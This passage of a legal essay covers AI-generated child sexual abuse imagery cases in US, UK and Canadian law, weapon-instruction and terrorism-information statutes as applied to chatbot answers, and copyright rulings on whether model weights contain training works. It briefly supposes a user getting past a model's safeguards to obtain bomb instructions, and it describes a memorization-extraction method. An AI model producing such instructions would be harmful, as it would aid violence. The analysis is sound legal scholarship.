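A third part of the act punishes people who offer or request CSAM. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two, although it applies even if the person making the offer has no images. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in an illegal transaction, just as it would not protect an offer to sell cocaine by someone who had only flour. Offering virtual images that are not obscene is not an offense under this provision if the person is open about what they are, but it is if the person passes them off as recordings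 of real children. Under *Williams*, the state can therefore act against the market without deciding whether each picture is real.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the government, he had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it produce explicit images, and used written prompts to make hundreds of images that meet the statutory definition. The government concedes that the images behind the charges do not depict a real child and cannot be linked to one.

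Prosecutors charged him with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing at least one obscene depiction under section 1466A(b)(1). He asked the trial court to dismiss the case, but Judge Peterson dismissed only the possession count, and the government appealed. As Lee notes, the challenge is as-applied, so a ruling for him would not strike down the statute itself.

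The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop and the software had crossed state lines, and Congress may regulate interstate commerce in obscenity. The panel replied that Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Prosecutors also admitted at the hearing that they would rely solely on possession in the home. The government then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults, but the judges found that the decision had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

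The remaining question was whether a compelling reason could override *Stanley*, as protecting victims had in *Osborne*. The government offered four justifications, and the panel held that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in *Free Speech Coalition*.

The first was grooming. The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images to persuade children to take part, and that realistic images may be more dangerous than the cartoons Kennedy mentioned. But the Supreme Court had said that the government may not ban speech just because it makes a crime somewhat more likely at some indefinite future time.

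The government also argued that such images make sexual activity with children seem normal to people who use them. In 2002, the Supreme Court had left room for this kind of argument if the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and abuse. Lee compared the government's two briefs, written about 25 years apart, and found largely the same assertions. The panel also looked at some of the research. In a 2021 report, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of offenders convicted of possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. In its 2012 report, however, the commission said that most research did not show that viewing the material causes sex offenses in the absence of other risk factors. The 2021 figure cannot settle the matter because it describes people whom the authorities had caught, most of them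 presumably with images of real children, and does not indicate whether the images led to the other conduct or the same people were inclined to both.

Kennedy had rejected the government's argument about the market for real images, reasoning that if artificial pictures were a perfect substitute, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child. The *Anderegg* panel followed him. His reply is not fully convincing, because it assumes that people abuse children in order to make pictures. The Senate report of 2003 described the pictures as a byproduct of abuse and not the primary reason for it. If the report is right, neither allowing artificial pictures nor banning them would prevent much abuse, so the government still lacks the evidence it needs.

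The last justification was difficulty of proof. As artificial images improve, prosecutors find it harder to show that a picture depicts a real child, and investigators may spend time looking for children who do not exist. The government made the same argument about proof in 2002, and the Supreme Court answered that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

The panel's reliance on *Free Speech Coalition* is a weak step. That case rejected these justifications for a law that also covered serious films and novels, while section 1466A(b)(1) covers only obscenity, which by definition has no serious value. A reason too weak to justify banning *Romeo and Juliet* might be strong enough to justify banning something worthless, and the government did point out that the new law was limited to obscenity. The panel's best answer comes from *Stanley*, which protected the films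 in a man's home regardless of their social worth. On that view, a ban on possession needs a compelling reason even if the material has no value. The judges treated the pictures as ordinary images and did not ask whether a model's output is speech.

Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately that the Supreme Court should give further guidance in an appropriate case. The concurrence adds an argument, which the government had not made, that demand for artificial images might increase demand for real ones as training material, since researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. The campaign group PACT similarly argues in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* that artificial images depend on the images from which the model learned.

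If the argument succeeded, the harm would again lie in production rather than in viewing. The argument is strong against someone who deliberately trains an adapter on recordings of abuse, but much weaker against a general model. The developer of a general model collected billions of pictures from the web without seeking out such recordings, and the model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography. Lee and Kolar acknowledged that the record in the case was insufficient to decide such questions.

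The ruling has brought calls for the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale and that their reasoning should be reconsidered. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), expects the case to reach the Court. The government ordinarily had until November 23, 2026, 90 days after the judgment, to seek review, though a justice can extend that deadline and a timely request for rehearing restarts the 90-day period.

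### Making, receiving and keeping

*Anderegg* protects only possession, and the defendant still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The production charge covers images he allegedly made on his own laptop, so he could win permanently on possession and still go to prison for creating the same files. People who kept obscene films had usually bought them from somebody else, but people who keep AI-generated images often made them. A right to keep such an image gives little protection to someone who had no right to make it, and the Seventh Circuit has not yet considered whether *Stanley* protects private production.

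Receiving an obscene image is also a crime, even if the recipient only wants to look at it at home. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions of a man who had received obscene Japanese-style cartoons of minors on a computer in a state employment office. It held that *Stanley* limits laws on possession but does not stop Congress from regulating the channels through which obscene material moves.

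In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit reached the same result for three anime images on Seaton's own computer. Seaton argued that the statute could not apply to him because the images showed no real children. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children", and that a reasonable jury could find these obscene.

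The jury also convicted Seaton of possessing images of real children, which investigators had recovered from among the deleted files on his hard drive. His lawyers argued that he could not have opened them without special software, which he did not have. The judges treated this as a question for the jury, which had heard that his search terms appeared to match the files. In England, by contrast, a person possesses a deleted file only if they can retrieve it, under *R v Porter*.

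After the Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing in December 2025, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to take Seaton's case, emphasizing that hand-drawn cartoons could never be mistaken for photographs. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) chose not to file a response unless the Court requested one. *Seaton* and *Anderegg* do not directly conflict, because *Seaton* concerns receipt and *Anderegg* concerns possession. The Eighth Circuit had earlier upheld section 1466A's possession provision against a facial challenge, but that ruling left open how it would decide a case like Anderegg's.

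Present American law looks roughly like this:

| Image | Making, sending or receiving it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a real child's abuse | The state may ban it (*Ferber*) | The state may ban it (*Osborne*) |
| Innocent picture of a real child, altered to look sexual | Appeals courts allow bans; the Supreme Court has not ruled | Appeals courts allow bans; the Supreme Court has not ruled |
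| Invented child, obscene | The state may ban distribution and receipt (*Whorley*, *Seaton*); the production charge in *Anderegg* is pending | The First Amendment protects it in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
| Invented child, not obscene | The First Amendment protects it (*Free Speech Coalition*), unless someone offers it as real (*Williams*) | The First Amendment protects it |

### When nobody can tell the difference

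The best argument for a broader ban is that allowing artificial images, even if they harm nobody, makes the law on real images unenforceable. Justice Thomas wrote in 2002 that if technology ever prevented prosecutors from proving that children were real, the government might have a compelling interest in banning some narrow category of otherwise lawful images.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, O'Connor (2002) would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which would exclude cartoons and statues, and upheld the ban on virtual images in that form. She conceded that perhaps no defendant had yet escaped conviction by claiming that a real image was computer-generated. But computer graphics were improving quickly, and she thought Congress did not have to wait for the harm to occur. She forecast the technology better than the Senate committee, which predicted in 2003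 that realistic images made without children would remain "prohibitively expensive" for the foreseeable future, whereas Anderegg allegedly made his on a laptop.

Reports of AI material have risen steeply. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline that received Meta's report, counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. But the 2024 figure was only about a third of one percent of the 20.5 million reports the center received that year. And Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data it had collected for training models. That is a serious problem, but a different one from a surge in artificial images. The center made a more relevant point in 2024, when it said that even images of invented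 children strain police resources and impede the identification of real victims.

However, a ban on keeping artificial images at home would do little about that workload. Investigators who find an unfamiliar picture must establish whether a child needs rescuing, even if the picture is legal. Authorities learn of most of these pictures because someone sent or uploaded them, which is already a crime if the pictures are obscene. A ban on possession could reduce the number of pictures only by deterring people from making them, and the production offense should deter them at least as well.

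Proving in court that a child is real is a more serious difficulty. After 2002, appeals courts generally let juries decide this from the images themselves, without requiring an expert or the child's name. That worked when artificial images looked artificial, but it will work less well now. Prosecutors can still rely on matches to files of known victims, but not for new images. The concurrence in *Anderegg* also cites a warning that offenders may edit pictures of real abuse to look computer-generated. Requiring an "AI-generated" label on lawful images would not solve the problem, because people with images of real children would add the label too.

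Even so, a defendant who says a picture is artificial must have obtained it somehow. If he made it with a model, prosecutors can charge production under section 1466A(a), and if he downloaded it, they can charge receipt. Neither charge requires the child to be real. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the picture was obscene and how the defendant got it. A court might also yet extend *Stanley* to private production. That would make Thomas and O'Connor's argument much stronger, because a person with real images could claim to have made them with a model and perhaps escape both charges.

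The PROTECT Act's other solution is to require the defendant to prove that no child was involved, which is easier for some defendants than for others. Someone who generated an image may have the prompts and settings to reproduce it, but someone who merely received it usually does not know how it was made. Kennedy warned in 2002 that proof would be at least as hard for an innocent possessor as for the government. It would be fairer to require the defendant only to produce some evidence that the image is artificial, and then require prosecutors to prove that it is not. The Law Lords preferred this approach for drug offenses in *Lambert*.

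### Britain and Canada

Since 1994, British law has treated a "pseudo-photograph", an image that appears to be a photograph, like a real photograph. Making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. Prosecutors need not prove that the child exists, so an AI image that no one can distinguish from a photograph is much easier to prosecute in Britain than in the United States.

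The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 extended the law to drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs. Section 62 makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to possess a "prohibited image of a child", including an imaginary child. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must either show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on particular parts of the body. The act excludes most classified films. It also gives a defense to people who had a legitimate reason for having the image, who had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or who received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

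In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, assessed 11,108 AI images from a single dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them criminal. It classed 2,562 of those as realistic enough to be pseudo-photographs and the other 416 as prohibited images under the 2009 act.

The British government acknowledged when it consulted on the offense in 2007 that it knew of no specific research linking such fantasy images to offenses against children. It relied on the view of the police and children's charities that the images reinforce abusers' feelings. The same justification failed in *Free Speech Coalition*. It could succeed in Britain because Parliament needs no compelling evidence to pass a criminal statute and the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate limits on expression to protect morals and prevent crime.

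Canada takes a middle course. Its ban on possessing child pornography covers imaginary people as well as real ones, and its Supreme Court upheld most of the ban in *R v Sharpe* (2001). Chief Justice McLachlin's majority opinion required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof. It accepted, on mixed evidence, that such material can distort how people think about children, encourage some to offend, and help them groom victims. A year later, the US Supreme Court considered much the same material, required a stronger connection to harm, and did not find one.

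But the Canadian majority also thought the ban went too far into private life, and it read two exceptions into the statute. One protects written or visual material, such as a diary or drawing, that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for personal use. The other protects certain private recordings of lawful sexual activity. Both exceptions cover making the material as well as possessing it. Canada therefore gives people who create material alone a more coherent right than *Stanley* does, although it gives none to someone who keeps another person's drawing. It is hard to say whether a person "creates alone" a picture made with an image generator, since the user supplies a sentence and the model supplies everything that makes the picture realistic. The reasons for the first exception, self-expression and a low risk to children, fit a sketch in a notebook better than they fit hundreds of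 photorealistic files.

### Other AI outputs

The closest analogy is a sexual deepfake of an adult. Like a morphed photograph of a child, it harms a real person, so a state need not predict what viewers will do to justify a ban. Because the harm comes mainly from circulation, the case for punishing people who share such images is stronger than the case for punishing someone who keeps one in secret. *Williams* applies more broadly because it concerns the offer rather than the image, so someone who advertises stolen card numbers can be guilty even if a model made them all up.

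Obscenity law covers only sexual material, and the Supreme Court has refused to create similar categories for other content that most people find repellent. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty and rejected the government's proposal to weigh the value of each kind of speech against the harm it does. A year later it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Both *Stevens* and *Free Speech Coalition* would count against a law that banned violent or hateful AI images because of their effect on viewers.

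The argument from indistinguishability can apply elsewhere, but only if the law already bans the real thing and copies keep the police from identifying it. Counterfeit money is an example, and the Supreme Court has let Congress restrict the size and color of printed pictures of banknotes. Most text can't be divided into real things and copies in this way. For example, working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether a person or a model wrote them.

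The distinction between harm in production and harm from viewing also weakens the case for banning such instructions, because writing them injures nobody and any harm depends on what a reader does next. *Stanley* nevertheless left room for bans on possession where the reasons are compelling, such as for defense information that the holder has reason to believe could be used to injure the United States. The rulings on sexual images do not determine how dangerous a document must be to justify such a ban.

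## Weapon instructions and other dangerous information

Governments have for decades regulated bomb-making instructions, the nearest precedent for a dangerous answer from a chatbot. Some laws control the information itself, regardless of the holder's intent. Others let people write and read what they like but punish anyone who shares instructions to help a crime or knowing that the recipient plans one. Legislatures wrote these laws with human authors and finished documents in mind, so they are hard to apply to a model that composes instructions on request.

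### Secret from the moment of creation

The strictest American control on information covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, this category continued the rigid secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project. The 1954 act that replaced the 1946 act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, or on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified.

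Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born secret". Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson explain in Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* that it counts as classified from the moment anyone creates it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have produced a classified document. The physicist would commit a crime only by disclosing it with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, whether or not the physicist wanted either result. The government can also ask a court to forbid the disclosure in advance.

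The best-known test of the act began in February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, arguing that any diligent reader could find the same material in public sources, and the government sued.

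In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade a magazine to publish the technical passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature, and he thought that even recognizing and combining the relevant public facts had taken skill. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and only five countries then had the weapon. Warren accepted that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but he reasoned that people can repeal bad laws and correct judges' errors, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

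The argument is strong for hydrogen bombs, but it is hard to limit to them. Almost any restriction looks minor compared with a small chance of annihilation, so a court needs a way to tell whether that chance is real. Warren had only sworn statements from experts, who disagreed completely.

The injunction lasted about six months. Other publications printed the information, the government abandoned the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on October 1, so the case left no appellate ruling on whether the government may treat a private person's own work as "born secret."

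Morland's method resembles that of a language model, which absorbs a great deal of public text and combines parts of it to answer a question. Zhang and Henderson think the act may well apply to AI and might therefore prevent states from making their own rules about nuclear information. The act also creates a practical problem for developers, who can't check a model's answers against secrets they are not allowed to know. Axios's *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported one solution. Since April of that year, Anthropic had been working with the government's nuclear security specialists to test one of its Claude models in a top secret environment.

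### A crime of having useful information

Britain goes further and punishes people for merely having certain information. Under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, a person may not collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant planned anything. In 2019, Parliament extended the section to people who only view such information online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15.

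Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 might cover a street map if read literally, but judges have narrowed it. The New Law Journal's *R v K* (2008) summarizes a 2008 Court of Appeal decision that the document must be likely to give a terrorist practical assistance, which excludes propaganda that only encourages violence. Four months later, the court found a conviction unsafe because the jury might have relied on material outside the section, according to the LCCSA's *R v Samina Hussain Malik* (2008). In *R v G and J* (2009), the House of Lords required prosecutors to prove that the defendant controlled the document, knew they had it, and knew what kind of information it contained.

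A person who meets all these conditions is still innocent if they had a reasonable excuse. In *R v K*, the Court of Appeal had accepted any purpose except terrorism as an excuse. The House of Lords rejected this in *R v G and J* (the passage appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom*, 2011). The Lords pointed out that the earlier reading would give a complete defense to a burglar who had details of the Home Secretary's home security system, because he only wanted her jewelry. The excuse must actually be reasonable, and the jury normally decides whether it is. The defendant G said he wanted to annoy prison officers, which the Lords thought no jury could accept as reasonable.

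Other excuses are more difficult. The defendant in *R v AY* (2010) had explosives manuals and a video on making a suicide vest. He said he had downloaded them to help Somalis defend themselves against an invasion. The Court of Appeal let him put this to a jury, though it suggested several ways for the prosecution to answer it. It also gave the easier example of a bomb disposal expert who keeps such documents to teach soldiers how to neutralize the devices. Once a defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it, as in *Lambert*. Since 2019, the statute has also listed three excuses: journalism, academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to suspect what the document contained.

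The case of Jobe, the "J" of *R v G and J*, shows how uncertain the defense can be. He pleaded guilty, withdrew the plea after *R v K*, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords ruled. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody can predict what a jury will find reasonable, especially as juries give no reasons. The court rejected the complaint, holding that new offenses always carry some uncertainty until courts interpret them. As another safeguard, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent before any prosecution under Section 58 can begin. That should stop some unjust cases, but it leaves a curious person dependent on an official's good judgment, which is close to Dubber's complaint about possession offenses generally.

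### Passing instructions on

The main American statute on weapon instructions, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), applies to people who teach, demonstrate or pass on ways to build or use a bomb, a similar destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. It does not apply to people who merely possess such information. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knew that the recipient intended to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Someone who posts instructions publicly, aware that a stranger might misuse them but not intending that, commits no offense under this statute.

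Congress took three terms to pass the law, partly because of First Amendment concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). A 1997 Justice Department report helped the bill advance by finding that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available on the internet and elsewhere. This availability was a reason to act, but it also weighed against banning the information itself, because by then a ban could have kept it from very few people.

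The constitutional limit comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A bomb manual would almost never meet that test, because its reader needs days or weeks to gather materials. If *Brandenburg* covered instructions as well as advocacy, prosecutors could almost never use section 842(p).

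In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killers. A contract killer in Maryland had followed many of the instructions in 1993 when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded for the purposes of argument that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped the killer. The court distinguished advocating murder in the abstract from helping someone commit a murder. Paladin settled before trial.

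The concession makes *Rice* a weaker precedent than it looks. The judges thought a jury could have inferred the publisher's intent from the book and its marketing, but they also suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw or knew that some readers would misuse a book. Publishers without such intent have had much more success in court. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable after two people relied on the book and became seriously ill. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* quotes the court's concern that such liability would deter people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, including beekeeping.

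*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that the recipient's identity can matter more than the content. Federal law prohibits giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of one group to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid even this. Supporters must know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism, but they need not intend to further its violence. The majority limited the ruling to support given to such a group or in coordination with it, and did not extend it to independent advocacy. A company that knowingly gave a designated group access to its model could therefore break the law even if every answer was harmless.

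### A stored answer

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to build a bomb. The model gives working instructions, and the user saves them out of curiosity. The company that runs the model had tried to prevent such answers and does not know about this one.

In England, a user who obtains weapon instructions from an AI model has probably committed an offense. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concludes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that section 58 applies to practical information obtained from a model just as it does to a downloaded manual. His report is the fullest official analysis of how terrorism law applies to generative AI. Because the user requested the instructions, there is little doubt that they knew what they had, so the case depends largely on their excuse. The statutory list of excuses does not include curiosity, but the list is not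 exhaustive and a jury might accept it. A safety tester who stores the same answer to improve the model's safeguards has a much better case, though academic research is the only kind of research the statute expressly protects. The prosecution would also have to prove that the instructions were of practical use, which may require an expert because models often produce plausible nonsense.

In the United States, a user who gets weapon instructions from a model but does not teach or distribute them commits no offense under section 842(p). If the instructions are for a nuclear weapon, the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to acquire Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, but a user who is only curious has no such intent. Espionage law, which punishes some people for keeping defense information, might conceivably apply, but courts have not decided whether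 it covers a secret that a model worked out.

If a user posts a model's weapon instructions on a public website, an English prosecutor can add a charge under the Terrorism Act 2006 if the user meant to help attackers or was reckless about doing so. An American prosecutor must prove that the user intended to help someone commit a crime or knew that a particular recipient planned one. For nuclear designs, it is enough that the user had reason to believe publication would injure the United States. If the user adds a call for violence, *Brandenburg* still protects the call itself unless it is likely to produce imminent crime.

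Under English law, the user's legal position changes most if they plan an attack. Hall explains that using a model with intent to commit terrorism is preparation for terrorism, which carries a maximum sentence of life, and that the user's computer becomes an article possessed for a terrorist purpose. In the United States, the model's answer would be evidence of intent, but prosecutors would still need to prove a substantial step, such as buying components, or an agreement with somebody else.

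| Law | User keeps the answer | User publishes it | User plans an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism law | Guilty, unless the user has a reasonable excuse | A further offense if the user intends to help attackers or is reckless about it | Guilty of preparing terrorism |
| US, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | No offense | Guilty only with intent, or with knowledge of the recipient's plan | No offense by the user, but the law of attempt or conspiracy may apply |
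| US Atomic Energy Act (nuclear weapon designs) | No offense without intent to injure the country or help a foreign one | Guilty if the user has reason to believe either will happen | Guilty if the user acquired the design in order to injure the country |

The company is probably safe in all three situations, because it neither intended the answer nor knew of the user's plan. It faces one theoretical risk in English law, under the Serious Crime Act 2007. People can be guilty of assisting an offense if they believe that someone will commit it and that their own conduct will help. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well believe that one of them will save such an answer. Hall thinks that this belief would be difficult to prove in practice without a specially adapted model. The act also has a defense for reasonable conduct, but Hall admits that a court would find it hard to judge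 whether it was reasonable to release a general model with many benefits and a few terrorist uses.

### A teacher without a mind

The company's position is much harder to defend morally if the user announces the plan in the conversation. If a student tells his chemistry tutor that he intends to bomb a station, and the tutor goes on with the lesson, the tutor is guilty under section 842(p). A model that receives the same message and keeps helping can't be guilty of anything, because it is not a person. If no employee reads the exchange, nobody at the company knows of the plan. The user has then received exactly the help that Congress meant to prevent, but no one has committed the crime of providing it. That changes if a human reviewer sees the message and lets the account continue, so a company has an unfortunate reason not to review conversations.

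English law on terrorist training has a similar gap. Receiving such training is a crime, but Hall, following the barrister and scholar Clive Walker, reads the offense as requiring a person to provide it. On that reading, the offense covers someone who uses a model that another person adapted for terrorist training, but not someone who teaches himself with a general model.

It is no easier to show that the company intended a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that if a user defeats a model's safeguards, the developer can point to those safeguards as proof that it never intended one. Paladin, by contrast, conceded intent. Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill* reports that a chatbot refused every version of an earlier question about hit men when the article's author repeated it in July. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer could still be negligent if it foresaw an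 attack and built no safeguards at all, but negligence does not satisfy section 842(p). English judges sometimes require people to counteract a danger they have created, as in a case about a man who dropped a lit cigarette and left it burning. Hall found no precedent for extending that duty to someone whose product helps others write things.

The Atomic Energy Act applies more broadly, because it requires only that the discloser had reason to believe harm would follow. If government testers warned a company about its model's nuclear answers and the company kept the model running unchanged, it would have trouble denying that it had such reason. It might still argue that it "communicated" nothing, because the user prompted the answer and no employee saw it. No court has yet ruled on that argument, but a court could reasonably reject it, since a company that sets up a machine to send messages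 to the public is usually responsible for sending them.

The absence of a human speaker can also hurt the company's defense. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that the traditional American test for expressive conduct depends on whether someone intended to convey a particular message. A company that says nobody there intended the bomb instructions has a good answer to a criminal charge, but it also weakens any claim that the instructions were its own speech. It would have to rely on its users' right to receive information, or on its own editorial choices in designing the model. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* accepts that the First Amendment does not protect outputs that amount to incitement, but adds that courts may still have to identify the speaker and decide whether that person was at fault.

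### Information that nobody has written yet

Laws that control information don't require proof that the company had a guilty mind, but there must be specific information for them to control. A model does not store its answers in advance, and Hall stresses that nobody, including the user, knows exactly what a chatbot will say.

Section 58 covers viewing "a document or record" over the internet, but Hall doubts that every conversation with a model counts as one, so someone who reads an answer without saving it may not be covered. However, many chat services save conversations automatically. A user who knows that the instructions are still in their account, and can reopen them, arguably possesses a record even if they never chose to save it. Under *R v Porter*, deleting the conversation beyond recovery would end the possession, but not liability for having collected the information.

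It is hard to say when information from a model becomes Restricted Data. The natural answer is when the model produces the text, which makes an ordinary user the first holder of a classified document. The alternative is to treat the weights as Restricted Data as soon as the model is able to produce it. *The Progressive* case gives this some support, because Judge Warren accepted that a combination of public facts could be secret. But the Morland article already existed, and a judge could read it. Warren also mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. Nobody would have treated Taylor's ability to do this as classified data. However, a person who works out a secret can choose to keep it, whereas a downloaded model will answer anyone who gets past its safeguards. That is a good reason to test models before release,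 but it does not turn a general ability into "data". If it did, everyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable model would hold classified material without knowing it.

Hall takes a more limited view of section 58. A model specially adapted to give terrorist attack advice could itself be a forbidden record, even though a user must ask it questions to get precise instructions. The House of Lords said much the same in *R v G and J* about an electronic key that gives access to other useful information. A general model would normally fall outside the section, because it is useful to everyone and not specifically to terrorists. Hall notes that possession would be hard to prove if the defendant only used the model online, but an adapted open-weight model on the defendant's own computer can be illegal to possess even if no one has used it.

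## When the model file itself is the prohibited object

In Hall's view, a specially adapted model could itself be a forbidden record, which treats the file as equivalent to the outputs people can get from it. If courts accepted that generally, legislatures would have little need for new laws about models, because anyone with a model that could draw an illegal picture would already possess the picture. In November 2025, judges in London and Munich reached opposite results on a version of this question in copyright cases. Britain has since passed a law against the tool itself.

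### Whether a model contains what it produces

Existing CSAM law is broad enough to raise the question of whether a model file could itself be prohibited. The UK's Protection of Children Act 1978 counts electronic data as a photograph if someone can convert it into one, and the US federal definition of a visual depiction is similar. These definitions cover a compressed picture, which, like a weights file, is a string of numbers until a program processes it.

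In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about training during the trial because it admitted there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK (Tobitt 2025, Press Gazette). The main copyright claim left was for secondary infringement, which Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* describes as importing, possessing or dealing with an article that one knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

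Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that a model could be an "article", as the law firm CMS notes, but held that an article must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's photographs. The model's size supports her conclusion for most pictures. The first public version took up about four gigabytes, and its developers had trained it on roughly two billion images, which leaves about two bytes per image, enough to store two letters of text.

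Getty has permission to appeal, whereas Stability was refused permission to appeal a narrower trademark finding against it, according to Mondaq. Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if nobody ever made a copy. If it wins, a file could become contraband because of how it was made, even though it contains nothing unlawful. That would fit the reasoning of *Ferber*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed bans on CSAM because of the harm done to children in making it. On that reasoning, a model trained on recordings of abuse could be banned because of how it was made, whatever it could produce.

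A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would return the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely intact, in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they asked for. The court held that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It reasoned that the lyrics could be stored as probabilities and still count as a reproduction, because a person could make them readable again with technical help. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. The first-instance judgment was not final when the court gave it.

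The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the evidence differed. The Munich judges had the lyrics in front of them and could rule out coincidence. Getty did not prove that Stable Diffusion had stored any of the photographs at issue. Whether a model contains a work therefore seems to be a factual question that researchers can test for each model and work.

Researchers say a model has memorized part of its training data when it can reproduce that part almost exactly. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities,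 so even slight uncertainty about each token lowers it sharply. A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would reproduce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. To succeed half the time, it would have to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average.

By that standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel but 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel. An older Llama model of similar size had memorized about 4% of the *Harry Potter* novel. The differences probably arise because popular books appear many times in the training data, in quotations as well as full copies. Image models also memorize, but apparently much less. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and obtained about 100 close copies.

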